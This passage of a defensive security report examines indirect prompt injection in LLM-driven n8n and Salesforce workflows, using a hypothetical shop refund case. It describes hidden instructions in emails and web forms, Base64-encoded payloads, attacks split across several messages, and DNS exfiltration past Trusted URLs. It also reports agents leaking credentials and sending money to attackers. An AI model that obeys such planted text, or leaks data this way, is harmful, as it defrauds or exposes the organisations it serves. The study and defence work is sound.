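Some of the 4,268 templates could hardly hurt anyone, because an "external action" in the study can be quite harmless. A Telegram bot that sends a model's answer back to the person who asked has a path to an outside service, but it is little more than a chatbot. The template that only saves Gmail drafts probably counts too, and a request that only looks something up might as well.

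Not every real action needs approval. In its playbook, n8n recommends a human check when output reaches people outside the organisation, when an action changes production data or other systems, and when a mistake would do too much harm. It suggests skipping the check for easily reversible actions and low-stakes internal output. By those standards, someone should probably approve the shop's refunds, but a workflow that posts a daily summary to the staff channel doesn't need approval. The study doesn't sort actions by the harm they could do, so the 3.9% doesn't measure how many templates lack an approval they should have.

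The search may also have missed some of the most exposed designs, because it follows the execution graph, while an agent's tools sit in the dependency graph. If an agent can send email through an attached tool and nothing follows the agent in the workflow, the search could find no path to an action. The template would then be counted among the 1,363 without one, even though its model can choose to send email at any time. The search could likewise miss human approvals placed between an agent and its tool, which n8n now allows.

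Tang and colleagues counted 3,435 links between agents and tools but don't give the number of templates affected, so the size of this error is unknown. The six-hop limit also leaves out any action further along a path.

### From public templates to running workflows

People who publish templates often leave out approval steps to keep the demonstration short. A company that copies one may add its own approvals or use the template unchanged. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that public templates lean towards tutorials and reusable examples, and that most production workflows may look different.

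In 16 of the 20 case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting an agent plan freely. One of these agents always looked up insurance coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. In the accompanying survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

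The survey figure suggests closer supervision than the n8n templates do, but a short run can still be unsafe. The refund workflow has only six nodes and pays the customer at the fourth. The survey figure shows how soon a person steps in, but not whether a payment or message has already gone out by then.

To exploit a path from the model to an action, an attacker must also be able to get text to the model. Tang and colleagues did not check for this because they started their search at the model. For example, a workflow that summarises its owner's sales figures every morning may have a direct path to Slack but take no input from outsiders. Fendley and colleagues looked for complete attacks and hijacked eight of 9,154 public n8n templates. That number is a minimum because it includes only the attacks their tool could carry out.

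No comparable count seems to exist for Langflow, Flowise or Copilot Studio. Researchers have built programs that check workflow graphs, but have tested them on collections of workflows that cannot show how common a weakness is. Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows for four developer frameworks, and 55% failed a rule requiring a human gate. They warn that this does not measure production systems. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) covers six frameworks, including Langflow. All 135 of its faulty workflows passed the frameworks' own validation, so a workflow that a platform accepts can still have a serious design fault.

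*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the model provider Anthropic, is the closest thing to data from live systems. It analysed 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8% seemed irreversible.

The 73% and 3.9% figures measure different things. Nearly half of Anthropic's calls came from software engineering, where a developer is often watching, and a long coding session adds many calls to the total. The n8n study counts each design once, however often it runs. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the company treats its figure as an upper bound.

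Even perfect classification would miss the refund workflow, because a model provider could see the request to extract the fields but not the refund request that n8n sends separately. The platform that runs the workflow has the records needed to count how often a person approves real payments and messages before they are sent, but no low-code platform appears to have published such a count.

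## Which trust boundaries are implicit, and what does each one assume?

When nobody approves actions in advance, the shop depends on the checks in its workflow graph. Many of the points that need a check are implicit trust boundaries, which the workflow crosses without marking them or testing anything there.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks three questions at each boundary: what data an attacker can control there, what powerful operation follows, and which component stands between the two. The paper audits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, but the questions suit a workflow graph just as well. The table lists eight boundaries in a workflow like the shop's, and its last column describes n8n.

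| Boundary | What the builder assumes | Who should check | What the editor shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to graph | The graph does what the request meant | Whoever publishes it | The nodes, but not a missing condition |
| Trigger data to prompt | The model will read the text without obeying it | The builder | The field's name, but not who can write to it |
| Model output to parameter | The value is right, and safe for that field | The builder | An expression |
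| Model output to branch | The model chose the right category | The builder | The condition, but not where the value came from |
| Node to stored credential | Whoever caused the run is entitled to the action | The builder and the credential's owner | The credential's name |
| One node to the next | An earlier node has checked the data | The builder | A line |
| Saved or imported workflow to later runs | Somebody has reviewed this version | Whoever imports, edits or publishes it | The current nodes and connections |
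| Platform to host | A workflow can't reach the server beneath it | The vendor and the server's administrator | Nothing |

### From a request to a graph

Suppose the shop's owner asks n8n Assistant for a workflow that refunds damaged items under $100, but only once per order. The model draws the six nodes but omits the once-per-order rule. The draft still looks complete because the missing condition leaves no gap on the canvas. To catch the mistake while the workflow is still a draft, the owner would have to compare the graph with the original request and know what to look for.

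### From trigger data to the prompt

The shop is assuming that the model will read the customer's email without following any instructions in it.

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Dehghantanha, 2026) reviews existing research on agents and includes no new experiments. It recommends treating emails, web pages and uploaded files as hostile when they enter a model's context, unlike documents that an organisation has vetted and controls. It also recommends that operators assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

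In the editor, the prompt contains an expression that inserts the email's text, but the expression doesn't show the builder that anyone can write to the inbox. Having an employee read each email first would help only partly. Fendley and colleagues point out that outsiders can put text where software reads it but people probably won't notice it, such as in an HTML comment, a collapsed section or characters that don't display.

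### From model output to parameters and branches

The model supplies the order number and amount in the refund request. The shop assumes that both are correct and that neither contains anything that could change the request's meaning.

Dehghantanha argues that, in classical security terms, a model is an "untrusted code generator", so its output needs validation before anything executes it. This description fits an agent that writes server commands better than it fits the extraction step, which returns only three fields. But those fields also need validation, because they determine whom the payment provider pays and how much.

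Dehghantanha also places the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise would undermine the whole system's security. The shop can still distrust the model's answers even if it is confident that nobody has tampered with the model. In the case of the late coffee machine, an intact model returned "damaged item" because the customer's email contained an instruction to do so.

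A natural safeguard is to check the output against a schema. For the coffee machine, the output might look like this:

```json
{
  "order": 5120,
  "amount": 95,
  "category": "damaged item"
}
```

Suppose the schema requires a whole number for the order, a number for the amount and one of the shop's categories. This output passes even though nothing was damaged, because the schema can check that "damaged item" is a category the shop uses but not whether the machine was damaged.

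Dehghantanha recommends checking what values mean as well as their format, for example by keeping file paths inside a permitted folder, allowing web requests only to listed domains and capping sizes. The shop's $100 limit is such a check, but it lets through $95 whether or not the shop owes the customer anything. To test the claim, the shop needs evidence from outside the email, such as an inspection of the returned machine.

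The category has more influence than the other two fields because it determines whether the refund happens. The IF node only checks whether the model's answer matches the words "damaged item", but it is named "Damaged and under 100?" in the editor, so a colleague could easily think that it checks for the damage itself.

### From a node to a stored credential

The payment provider receives a refund request with the shop's valid login but can't tell that a stranger's email started the run. The refund node can therefore become a confused deputy, a risk that Fendley and colleagues also see in agents on n8n and GitHub.

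By default, an n8n workflow uses one fixed credential no matter who runs it. According to n8n's *End-user credentials*, this can expose one person's access and data to everyone else who runs the workflow. n8n is previewing an alternative in which each user connects their own account and the workflow uses the account of whoever triggered it. For example, a workflow that reads Gmail messages would read the inbox of the employee who ran it.

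The alternative requires an Enterprise plan and works only with OAuth, a standard that lets people grant access to an account without sharing the password. It supports only three triggers: starting the workflow by hand, n8n's own chat interface, and a trigger for MCP, a protocol that AI applications use to call tools. It does not support triggering by incoming email. n8n also tells users not to rely on preview features in production.

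Even a finished version that accepted emails would not solve the shop's problem. The customer has no account that can issue refunds, so the workflow would still have to use the shop's account. The shop has to add its own check that this customer is owed this refund.

People with editor access to a shared workflow can also use all the credentials in it, including ones not shared with them, according to n8n's *Share with others*. They can't edit the nodes that use those unshared credentials, but they can edit the rest. The shop's IF node needs no credential, so an employee with editor access could raise its limit from $100 to $1,000. The refund node would then pay the larger amounts, even though the employee can't edit that node. The restriction protects the node's settings but not the values it receives from other nodes.

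When someone shares a credential directly, however, the recipients can run and publish workflows with it but can't see or edit its details, according to n8n's *Share credentials securely*. In a team project, a member can also add a personal credential to a workflow without sharing it. Other members can then see that the workflow has the credential but can't use it unless its owner shares it with them.

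The editor doesn't always make it clear whose credential a node uses. In the n8n community forum thread *Security risk using credentials from other users in the same n8n instance?*, konradsl reported accidentally using another person's credential. A new node had selected it by default, and its title named only the service, Microsoft Outlook. Someone replied that this was by design, because anyone with access to a workflow can use its credentials. The thread may predate the current rules for team projects.

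Parts of a credential can also change from run to run. In another thread, Ajith_Chandran, in *[clarification] n8n expression Credential evaluation*, asked about an expression in a credential field, and the reply confirmed that n8n fills it in from the current run's data. If that data comes from a webhook call, the outside caller supplies part of the login.

Other platforms set tighter rules for who may use a login. Datadog, a monitoring company that also offers workflow automation, requires both permission to run a workflow and separate access to each connection it uses. This would stop an employee from borrowing a colleague's login through a shared workflow, but it would not stop the customer's false claim, because the account running the workflow would have all the access it needed.

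### From one node to the next

The order number passes through the extraction step, the IF node and the refund request before it reaches the shop's database. Whoever built the database step might assume that one of these has checked the number, but none of them compares it with the shop's own records.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) uses the term "trust inheritance" for cases where a later component accepts an earlier one's output without an independent check. In one hypothetical example, a mailbox assistant reads an email containing a hidden instruction, changes an account number and marks the entry as verified. When a genuine payment request arrives, the new account number goes into the draft payment. The "verified" mark gave no protection because it came from the component the attacker had manipulated.

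Schwarz describes 41 risk patterns and tested 32 of them in August and September 2025. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a DeepSeek model, with 50 or 100 fresh sessions per model for each pattern. The tests measured only the text the models produced, because the models had no tools.

One test hid an instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. How often the models went beyond decoding the string depended on the wording of the surrounding task. When the request presented it as a riddle, the models decoded it almost every time, and DeepSeek's model went beyond decoding in 35 of 100 runs, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini in 8. When the request presented the same string as code to analyse, none of the models went beyond decoding in 300 runs.

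In another test, the models had to correct a text that contained a hidden request for a program that records keystrokes. They extracted the request in 91% to 99% of runs. In a follow-up step, Gemini wrote code for such a program in 29% of runs, DeepSeek's model in 26% and GPT-4o in 3%.

This matters for workflows because they often include steps that decode, translate or correct text. A filter on the original email could miss a hidden instruction that a later step turns into plain language. Schwarz recommends treating transformed text as untrusted until something checks it again, and never raising its trust level just because an earlier step labelled the data as internal.

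However, Schwarz left nine patterns untested, including the two closest to a workflow: trust passing from component to component, and a manipulated planner directing the component that carries out actions. In the experiments, some older models acted on text they were only supposed to transform, but the experiments didn't measure how often such an error would get through a chain of nodes and cause a side effect.

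The order of the nodes matters too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a permission check that runs after the action it was supposed to prevent. In n8n, a fraud check drawn on a separate branch below the refund would run after the money had been sent, so it could only report the fraud.

### From a saved workflow to later runs

The shop assumes that somebody has reviewed the version running today, although anyone with editor access may have changed it since the last review.

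Anyone who imports a workflow also assumes that the file does what its description claims. The importer supplies the credentials, so steps designed by a stranger run with the importer's authority. The canvas shows each node's name and connections, but the addresses it calls and the expressions it uses are in its settings, where a quick look may miss them.

Some platforms offer a formal review but don't require it by default. Activepieces, another automation platform, can keep a new workflow offline until an approver has looked at it. According to Activepieces' *Flow Approvals*, this applies only to projects marked as sensitive, which is off by default, and administrators can publish without approval even in those projects. Workato's *Review and approve deployments* describes a similar setting for all deployments in a workspace, which need no review or approval when it is off.

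### From the platform to its host

The other seven boundaries lie inside the platform, which runs on a server. People who build a workflow assume it can't read the server's files, other people's workflows, or credentials that its own nodes don't use. The vendor has to write the code that keeps these apart, and whoever installs the platform decides what it can reach on the server.

Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw as a system in which every component runs with the agent's full privileges, so a fault in any component can expose everything that the user who launched the agent can reach. Low-code platforms may separate their components better. But n8n, one such platform, has to decrypt a credential to log in with it, so an attacker who took over n8n could probably use many customers' or colleagues' accounts at once.

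Ordinary security scanners often fail to detect missing checks in agent software. Zhang and colleagues tested a commercial scanner on 217 known OpenClaw flaws that they had not used to write their own rules. The scanner found 21.7% of the flaws with its standard rules and 66.8% with the new rules, which cover patterns specific to agents. The new rules also raised many alarms on live code, and a person would have to sort through those alarms. This kind of scanner analyzes the platform's source code, so it wouldn't show whether the shop's own graph was safe.

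### Why the boundaries disappear from view

An ordinary connection on the canvas looks the same whether it carries a constant, a stranger's text or a model's guess. The refund node's expression, `{{ $json.amount }}`, would be the same whether an employee typed the amount, a customer entered it in a web form or a model found it in an email.

A small change can therefore remove a safeguard without changing how the workflow looks. Suppose the shop's staff originally read each complaint and forwarded the genuine ones to a private address, which triggered the workflow. Later, to save them the trouble, the shop connects the trigger to the public support inbox. Only one setting changes, but every connection after the trigger now carries text that nobody has read.

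### Following untrusted data through the graph

The shop can find these crossings with taint tracking, a technique from software security that labels data from untrusted sources and follows where it goes. For a small workflow, a printout of the graph and a red pen are enough.

1. Label each source trusted or untrusted, according to who can write to it.
2. Carry the taint along the connections, through any node that copies, merges or reformats the data.
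3. If any of a model's input was tainted, treat all its output as tainted.
4. When tainted data decides a branch, treat the actions on that branch as affected too.
5. Remove the taint only where a check compares the value with something an outsider can't control.
6. Mark every sink that tainted data still reaches or affects.

The rule about models is strict because nobody can reliably trace each field in a model's output to the words in its input that produced it. For example, a hidden sentence about the category could also change the amount.

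The rule about branches is easy to forget because the category never appears in the shop's refund request. Someone following only the values would miss that the category determines whether the request is sent.

In the refund workflow, the email is the only untrusted source at the start. The payment provider's address, the credential and the $100 limit are trusted because the shop set them. The taint passes from the email to all three of the model's fields, which then influence side effects in five places.

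| Tainted value | What it affects | Check on the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Whether the refund goes out | Must be "damaged item" | Unchecked |
| Order number | Which order gets the refund | Its type, at most | Unchecked |
| Amount | How much the customer gets | Must be under $100 | Limited |
| Order number | Which database entry changes | Its type, at most | Unchecked |
| Refund details | What the staff message reports | None against the shop's records | Unchecked |

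Four of the five crossings are unchecked. The fifth limits the loss on each refund but doesn't confirm that the amount is right. The payment provider may have its own rules, such as refusing to refund more than the customer paid, but the shop can't see those rules in its graph and shouldn't rely on them without asking the provider.

The table suggests that the shop could start by looking up the order in its own database, confirming that it belongs to the sender and taking the amount from that record. The order number and amount would then no longer depend on the model alone. The ownership check would work only if the sender's address were genuine, and people can forge addresses. Two unchecked crossings would remain, because the category would still decide the refund and appear in the staff message. A lookup can't check either one, because the shop's records don't show whether a machine arrived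 broken.

Dehghantanha proposes a related measure called privilege-escalation distance (PED), which counts the steps on the shortest path from an untrusted input to a privileged action:

PED = the minimum of dist(u, p), over all untrusted inputs u and privileged actions p.

In the refund workflow, the path runs from the trigger to the extraction step, to the IF node, to the refund request, a distance of 3. If the shop used an agent with a refund tool instead, the path would run from the trigger to the agent to the tool, a distance of 2. Dehghantanha interprets a longer distance as more barriers to an attack.

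The distance is useful for spotting very short paths, but it counts every step, whether or not the step checks anything. If the shop replaced the IF node with one that rounded the amount to the nearest dollar, the distance would still be 3, but the $100 limit would be gone. Adding another node that tidied up the order number would raise the distance to 4 without making an attack harder. The taint method takes longer but would catch both changes.

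The method's main drawback is that it marks a lot of output as tainted. This includes output from any workflow in which a model reads public text, even one that only posts a daily news summary to the staff channel. The method finds the trust boundary crossings, but the owner still has to decide which could do enough harm to need a check.

The unchecked email can also affect later workflows. Once the shop's database marks the coffee machine as refunded, the entry looks like any other record, and next month's accounts workflow will probably trust the database. Unless the shop records which entries came from unchecked emails, that workflow will count the false claim as a real case of damage.

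## How can outside text take over a workflow's tools and branches?

The customer with the late coffee machine got a $95 refund because the model followed the instruction in one hidden sentence. The customer had no login, and every node after the model worked as the shop had built it to. Indirect injections into other workflows follow much the same sequence, whether the text arrives by email, web form or chat message.

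### From a stranger's text to the owner's credential

Outside text enters a workflow through its trigger, and it includes more than the body of a message. Fendley and colleagues list the fields that an outsider controls in n8n's triggers. For an email, these include the subject, the sender's address, the headers and any attachments. A web form can have hidden fields, and a Telegram message carries the sender's profile details. Even a prompt that includes only an email's subject line therefore contains text from an outsider.

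An expression then copies the text into a prompt alongside the builder's instructions. Earlier nodes may have shortened or reformatted the text, and the builder may have added a heading or a warning. The warning is also just text in the prompt, so the model may not follow it.

Fendley and colleagues found an example in GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. Google publishes a component there that runs its coding agent, Gemini CLI, when someone comments on a project. The prompt put the outsider's comment under its own heading and labelled it untrusted, and the software restricted which commands the agent could run. The researchers still got the agent to reveal a credential. Google has since fixed the flaw.

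Once the text is in the prompt, it can change what the model chooses. Without the hidden sentence, the extraction step would probably have returned "late delivery" for the coffee machine. The attacker only needs the model to choose a different one of the options it already has.

The platform then carries out the choice with the owner's stored credential, which makes it a confused deputy.

Human review before the run helps only if the text stays the same afterwards. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks in which an outsider posts something harmless, waits for an employee to review it, and edits it before the agent reads it. An attacker can't edit an email after it arrives but can edit a document it links to. If a manager checked a linked receipt and the workflow then fetched it again, the model might read a different receipt.

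### Taking over a tool and changing a category

A hostile email can make an agent call a tool that the task didn't need, or call the right tool with the attacker's values. Suppose the shop uses an agent node with refund and order-lookup tools, and a customer asks where a parcel is. A hidden instruction leads the agent to issue a refund as well. An employee who knew what the customer had asked could spot the refund in the log, because the run should have contained only a lookup.

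Changing a category leaves no such trace. The model in the six-node workflow returns "damaged item", a permitted answer that appears in the log of every legitimate refund, so a filter for forbidden output finds nothing. The model's safety training may not help much either, since sorting an email into a category is a harmless task.

| | Taking over a tool | Changing a category |
|---|---|---|
| What the model returns | An unnecessary call, or one with the attacker's values | A permitted category that is wrong |
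| What limits the attacker | The attached tools and their own limits | The branches that someone has drawn |
| What the log shows | An unexpected call | An ordinary run |
| How staff could notice | By comparing the calls with the task | By comparing the category with the email |

Changing a category gives the attacker fewer options than steering an agent does. If the shop has four categories, the attacker can choose among four outcomes at most. In the refund workflow, the worst of these is one refund of less than $100 for each email. An agent with a refund tool could call it several times in one run, for different orders and amounts, unless the tool had its own limit.

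A wrong category can also keep a message from reaching a branch. Suppose the shop adds a "suspected fraud" category that alerts the manager. A dishonest customer would want the model to choose any other category so that the manager gets no alert. In a workflow that sorts security reports, hidden text could get a genuine warning filed as spam if an attacker could get that text into the same prompt as the warning.

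That can happen when a workflow handles several messages together. The shop might sort its emails in batches of twenty to save on model calls. One hostile email would then share a prompt with nineteen legitimate ones and could change their categories too.

### Searching for workflows that outsiders can hijack

Fendley and colleagues built a program called JAW to find agents that outsiders can take over in public workflows. They count an attack as successful if the agent does one of the following:

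- reveals a credential,
- reads or changes data that the outsider can't reach directly, or
- sends a request of the attacker's choosing to a connected service.

Tang and colleagues' count of n8n templates started at the model and searched forward for an outside action. JAW starts at the trigger and searches forward for an agent. It does so on a graph much like the one on an n8n canvas, except that each connection also records the condition for following it. Fendley and colleagues call this a guarded workflow graph. Every connection e has a label with two parts:

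λ(e) = (γₑ, δₑ)

The guard, γₑ, is the condition that must be true for the run to take that connection. The transfer, δₑ, describes how the workflow's data changes along it, for example when a node copies an email's subject into a field called "topic".

To test a path from a trigger to an agent, JAW adds up the guards one connection at a time. It starts with no conditions, so Φ₀ is simply true, and then

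Φᵢ = Φᵢ₋₁ and γᵢ,

where it evaluates each guard γᵢ on the data as the earlier transfers left it. By the end of the path, Φ contains every condition that the run must meet. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, then tries to meet them all by changing only what an outsider controls. It can choose an email's subject, sender and text. It can't choose the owner's settings, supply a credential or grant an approval.

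Suppose the shop put a single filter in front of its agent node. JAW's rules would lead to these results:

| Filter before the agent | Can an outsider satisfy it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The subject contains "refund" | Yes, by writing the word | Feasible |
| The email comes from the manager's address | Yes, by forging the address | Feasible |
| A setting that the shop has fixed at "off" must be "on" | No | Infeasible |
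| Code that the workflow downloads during the run must approve | The program can't tell | Unknown |

The second result is slightly pessimistic, because mail systems often catch forged addresses.

A feasible path shows only that an outsider's text can start the agent. JAW therefore runs an isolated copy of the workflow with marked text to find which fields reach the model, and tests which tools the agent can use. It then tries to take over the agent, revising the text after each failure. It records a success only when it has evidence of the effect, such as a planted secret appearing in a public comment or a changed database.

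#### What JAW found

JAW could hijack 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows (about 3.7%) and eight of 9,154 n8n templates (about 0.09%). Both percentages would be higher if they covered only workflows with agents, because the two collections include many workflows without them. In every GitHub case that Fendley and colleagues describe, the agent leaked a credential.

They don't explain why so few n8n templates could be hijacked, but the kinds of agent involved may account for much of the difference. A coding agent on GitHub often has access to files, commands and the project's credentials, while an n8n agent can use only the tools its builder attaches. The 4,174 hijackable workflows involve 15 widely used components, an average of nearly 280 workflows each, so one weak component can expose hundreds of projects.

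In the two n8n cases the researchers describe, the builder had given the agent a powerful tool. One agent could query a database from a chat, and the other could run commands on a server when a Telegram user asked. Neither had safeguards in its prompt or code.

JAW may also have missed some n8n designs, because it doesn't count a path as feasible if an important condition depends on a value it can't determine. A model's answer is probably such a value, so JAW could class a template with a classifier in front of its agent as unknown. An attacker might get past that classifier by changing the category it assigns.

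The refund workflow wouldn't count as hijackable either, because its model has no tools. The figure of eight therefore doesn't measure how many n8n templates would act on a wrong category. The shop could test its own workflow by adding a misleading instruction to each of 100 old complaints about late delivery and running them through the extraction step with the refund node disconnected. The share classified as "damaged item" would show roughly how often that wording works with that model and prompt.

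#### What the attacker has to know

Fendley and colleagues also tested how much JAW depended on its knowledge of the workflow. They tried three models on each of three GitHub workflows, allowing up to ten rounds of revision. With all its information, JAW succeeded in all nine combinations, after an average of 2.3 to 6 rounds. When they withheld the condition for starting the agent, JAW failed in eight of the nine.

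On GitHub, an attacker can read that condition in a public project's workflow file. The shop's n8n workflow is private, which gives it some protection, though less if the shop copied a public template. But the six-node version has no condition to discover, because every email to the support inbox starts a run.

Searching for weak workflows takes little time or money. JAW took an average of 52 seconds to analyse a workflow's paths. For workflows with a feasible path, running the copy took another eight minutes and cost $0.62 in model use. The final stage took less than an hour for 90% of the workflows that reached it.

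The newest models may do better than these results suggest. Both n8n cases used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. The GitHub cases used a wider range of models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer models have since been released by the same companies. The 720 failed attempts that Willison reported against recent Claude models suggest that some agents have become much harder to take over, at least when they have their vendor's own protections.

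### SalesBleed and the public web form

Companies use Salesforce's customer relationship management (CRM) software to keep records of their customers and deals, and its Agentforce platform to build agents that work with those records. On 24 September 2026, the security company Zenity published an attack on Agentforce that it called SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the attack worked.

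Zenity's researchers attacked an Agentforce agent through Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that puts a form on a company's public website. Each submission becomes a lead, a record of a possible customer. The researchers hid instructions in a submission. When the agent later processed the lead, it followed the instructions by looking up other records and sending out company names and deal sizes. The attacker needed no account at the company, and nobody there had to click on anything.

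Salesforce's Trusted URLs control was supposed to stop agents from leaking data through links to unapproved URLs. The researchers got around it by sending the data in DNS lookups, the requests computers make to find the IP address for a website's name.

The attack required the company's agent to open the lead. The instruction stayed inactive in Salesforce until an employee asked the AI to process the record, according to the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026). The employee had little reason to be suspicious, since handling leads is part of the job. By then the text also looked like one of the company's own records, although a stranger had written it.

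The agent's permissions determined how much it could leak. Zenity's researchers asked only for company names and deal sizes, but Poireault quotes them as saying the attack could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach. In a typical setup, that includes accounts and contacts. An agent that needs to read only one lead can therefore expose the whole customer database if its query tool can reach all of it.

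According to a Japanese news report, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), an attacker could also use the same route to get Agentforce to post phishing messages in Slack. Employees might well trust such a message because it would come from their company's own assistant.

Zenity told Salesforce about the flaws in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, five weeks before the details became public. Poireault describes a demonstration by researchers and mentions no real victims.

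This was the second such attack through the same form in about a year. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the earlier one, which also hid instructions in a Web-to-Lead submission to get at CRM data. The security company Noma discovered that attack, which had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The news site Salesforce Ben reported that Noma advised enforcing Trusted URLs, which SalesBleed later bypassed, and searching existing leads for suspicious text.

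The August fix repaired the link filter and closed the route SalesBleed had used to get data out, but it doesn't stop an agent from following instructions in a lead. A company would still have to consider what else the agent could do inside Salesforce, such as changing a record. Noma's advice to search existing leads was sensible because a hostile submission stays in the database after the vendor installs a fix.

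Other products have had the same problem. Zenity's *zero click attacks when ttps resurface across platforms* traces it back to June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger got a Bing agent to leak data by displaying an image. Two years later, a flaw called EchoLeak let a crafted email leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Attack rates in simulated workplaces

SalesBleed shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it does. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested this in simulations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce, across 14 areas of work such as business workflows, finance and customer service. An automated attacker developed the attacks, and people reviewed them. For each attack, a program checked the simulated accounts to see whether the harm, such as an unauthorised payment, had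 happened.

The test set has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks. The rest are ordinary jobs, included because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all work, which would make it useless. Agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit did worst when the hostile text came from a third party, and 55.7% of those attacks succeeded. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most robust, but more than 25% of attacks on it still succeeded.

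These are overall rates across all 14 areas, not estimates for business workflows in particular. Chen and colleagues also refined the attacks on a stand-in agent before the test, so the rates show what a well-equipped attacker might achieve. The average hostile email would probably succeed less often. The tested agents chose their own steps, while the refund workflow's graph rules out most of the actions those agents could take.

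The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All of them are much newer than the Gemini model in JAW's two n8n cases, so the problem isn't confined to old models. But the agents also differed in their surrounding software, so comparing two agents doesn't show which model is safer.

#### Email and payments

Agents were easier to attack through email, messaging and calendars than through payment, shopping and travel-booking services. They often ignored even obvious hostile instructions when using the financial services. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive those services are.

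The shop's workflow takes in email and pays out money, so both findings apply to it. In the version with an agent node, the model's input lists a refund tool, which may make the model more cautious. In the six-node version, the extraction model receives an email and a list of categories. Unless the prompt mentions refunds, nothing in that input indicates that the model's answer will move money, so the model may be less cautious. The fixed graph protects the shop in other ways, but it could remove this source of caution.

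One of the attacks on a payment service split the hostile request across three messages. An email contained an instruction to change the user's emergency contact, a Slack message added a task to send that contact a deposit, and a calendar note contained an instruction to work through the to-do list. Each request looked ordinary, but together they caused the agent to send the user's money to the attacker. A filter that examined one message at a time could have passed all three.

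Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software often carried out a harmful action and then refused it, a pattern Cartagena and Teixeira also found. Chen and colleagues think this happens because the agents request several tool calls at once, without checking the consequences of each.

### Trust between agents

Larger workflows often divide a job among several agents. Suppose the shop has one model summarise each email and a second agent, which has the refund tool, act on the summary. The hidden sentence could then influence the second agent indirectly, by causing the first model to write that an employee had confirmed the damage. The second agent would not receive the customer's email, only the false statement from the shop's own workflow.

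Schwarz described this trust inheritance but didn't test it between components. Results from Chen and colleagues give some indirect evidence for it. They placed hostile instructions in emails and other outside content, in tool descriptions, and in skills, which are stored instructions for a particular kind of task. Attacks through tool descriptions and skills succeeded more often than those through outside content. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat outside content as more foreign and trust what seems to belong to their own system.

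Like a tool description, a summary from another agent seems to belong to the system, so an agent may trust it too readily. The experiment didn't include messages from other agents, so it doesn't show how readily agents believe them. The effect depends on the software around the model. OpenClaw resisted hostile tool descriptions much better than the OpenAI and Google agents did.

Agents can also act on messages that only appear to come from colleagues. In one of the simulated attacks, a forged email thread implied that the user had already approved sharing some data. The agent retrieved confidential records and sent them to the attacker. In another, a malicious link appeared in a Slack channel, a message from someone posing as a colleague followed, and the agent opened the link.

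A customer could try the same thing on the shop by emailing it an invented exchange in which the manager promises a refund. Neither the agent nor a model that summarised the email for it could tell from the text alone whether the manager had written those words. The workflow would have to check for the approval somewhere customers can't write, such as a field in the order record that only staff can edit.

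## What happens when model output becomes a query, a web request or code?

A forged promise from the manager works only if a model treats it as genuine. Other attacks take effect at the next node, when a database, web server or interpreter receives the model's output and treats part of it as a command. Security engineers call this injection, and they had a standard remedy for most receiving systems long before language models existed.

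| Sink | What the node does with the string | Classic flaw | Standard remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Puts it into a command for the database | SQL injection | Pass it as a bound parameter |
| HTTP request | Uses it in an address or a body | Server-side request forgery, or altered fields | Allow only listed addresses, and fill in the body field by field |
| Template | Merges it into a text with placeholders | Template injection | Keep the template fixed and pass the string in as data |
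| Code interpreter | Runs it | Code injection | Avoid running it, or isolate whatever runs |

### Database queries

The fifth node in the refund workflow marks the order as refunded. It does this in SQL, the language that most business databases use. Suppose the builder pasted the order number into the command with an expression:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE id = {{ $json.order }}
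```

For the late coffee machine, the expression becomes 5120 and one entry changes. But a hostile email might get the model to return 5120 followed by a condition that is true of every order. The database would mark every order as refunded, because it receives a single piece of text with nothing to show which part the builder wrote.

A bound parameter keeps the two parts separate:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
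WHERE id = $1

-- sent separately, as value 1: {{ $json.order }}
```

The database interprets the command before it uses the value, so the value can't add a condition. Given the same hostile answer, it would treat the whole answer as an order number and either find no match or report an error. Binding works however the attacker words the email, because it doesn't rely on detecting suspicious text.

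A schema that accepts only whole numbers would also stop this attack. Unlike the schema, binding can protect a field that has to hold ordinary text, such as the customer's reason for wanting a refund.

Neither measure helps when the order number is valid but wrong. If the model returns 5121, the bound query runs without error and marks another customer's order as refunded. Before the fourth node pays out, the shop has to confirm that the order belongs to the person who sent the email.

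*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a real chatbot that lacked this check. It took an order number from a customer's message and looked it up without checking whose order it was. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, so an outsider could try them in turn and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. Binding would not have prevented this, because every number was a real order number.

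### When the model writes the whole query

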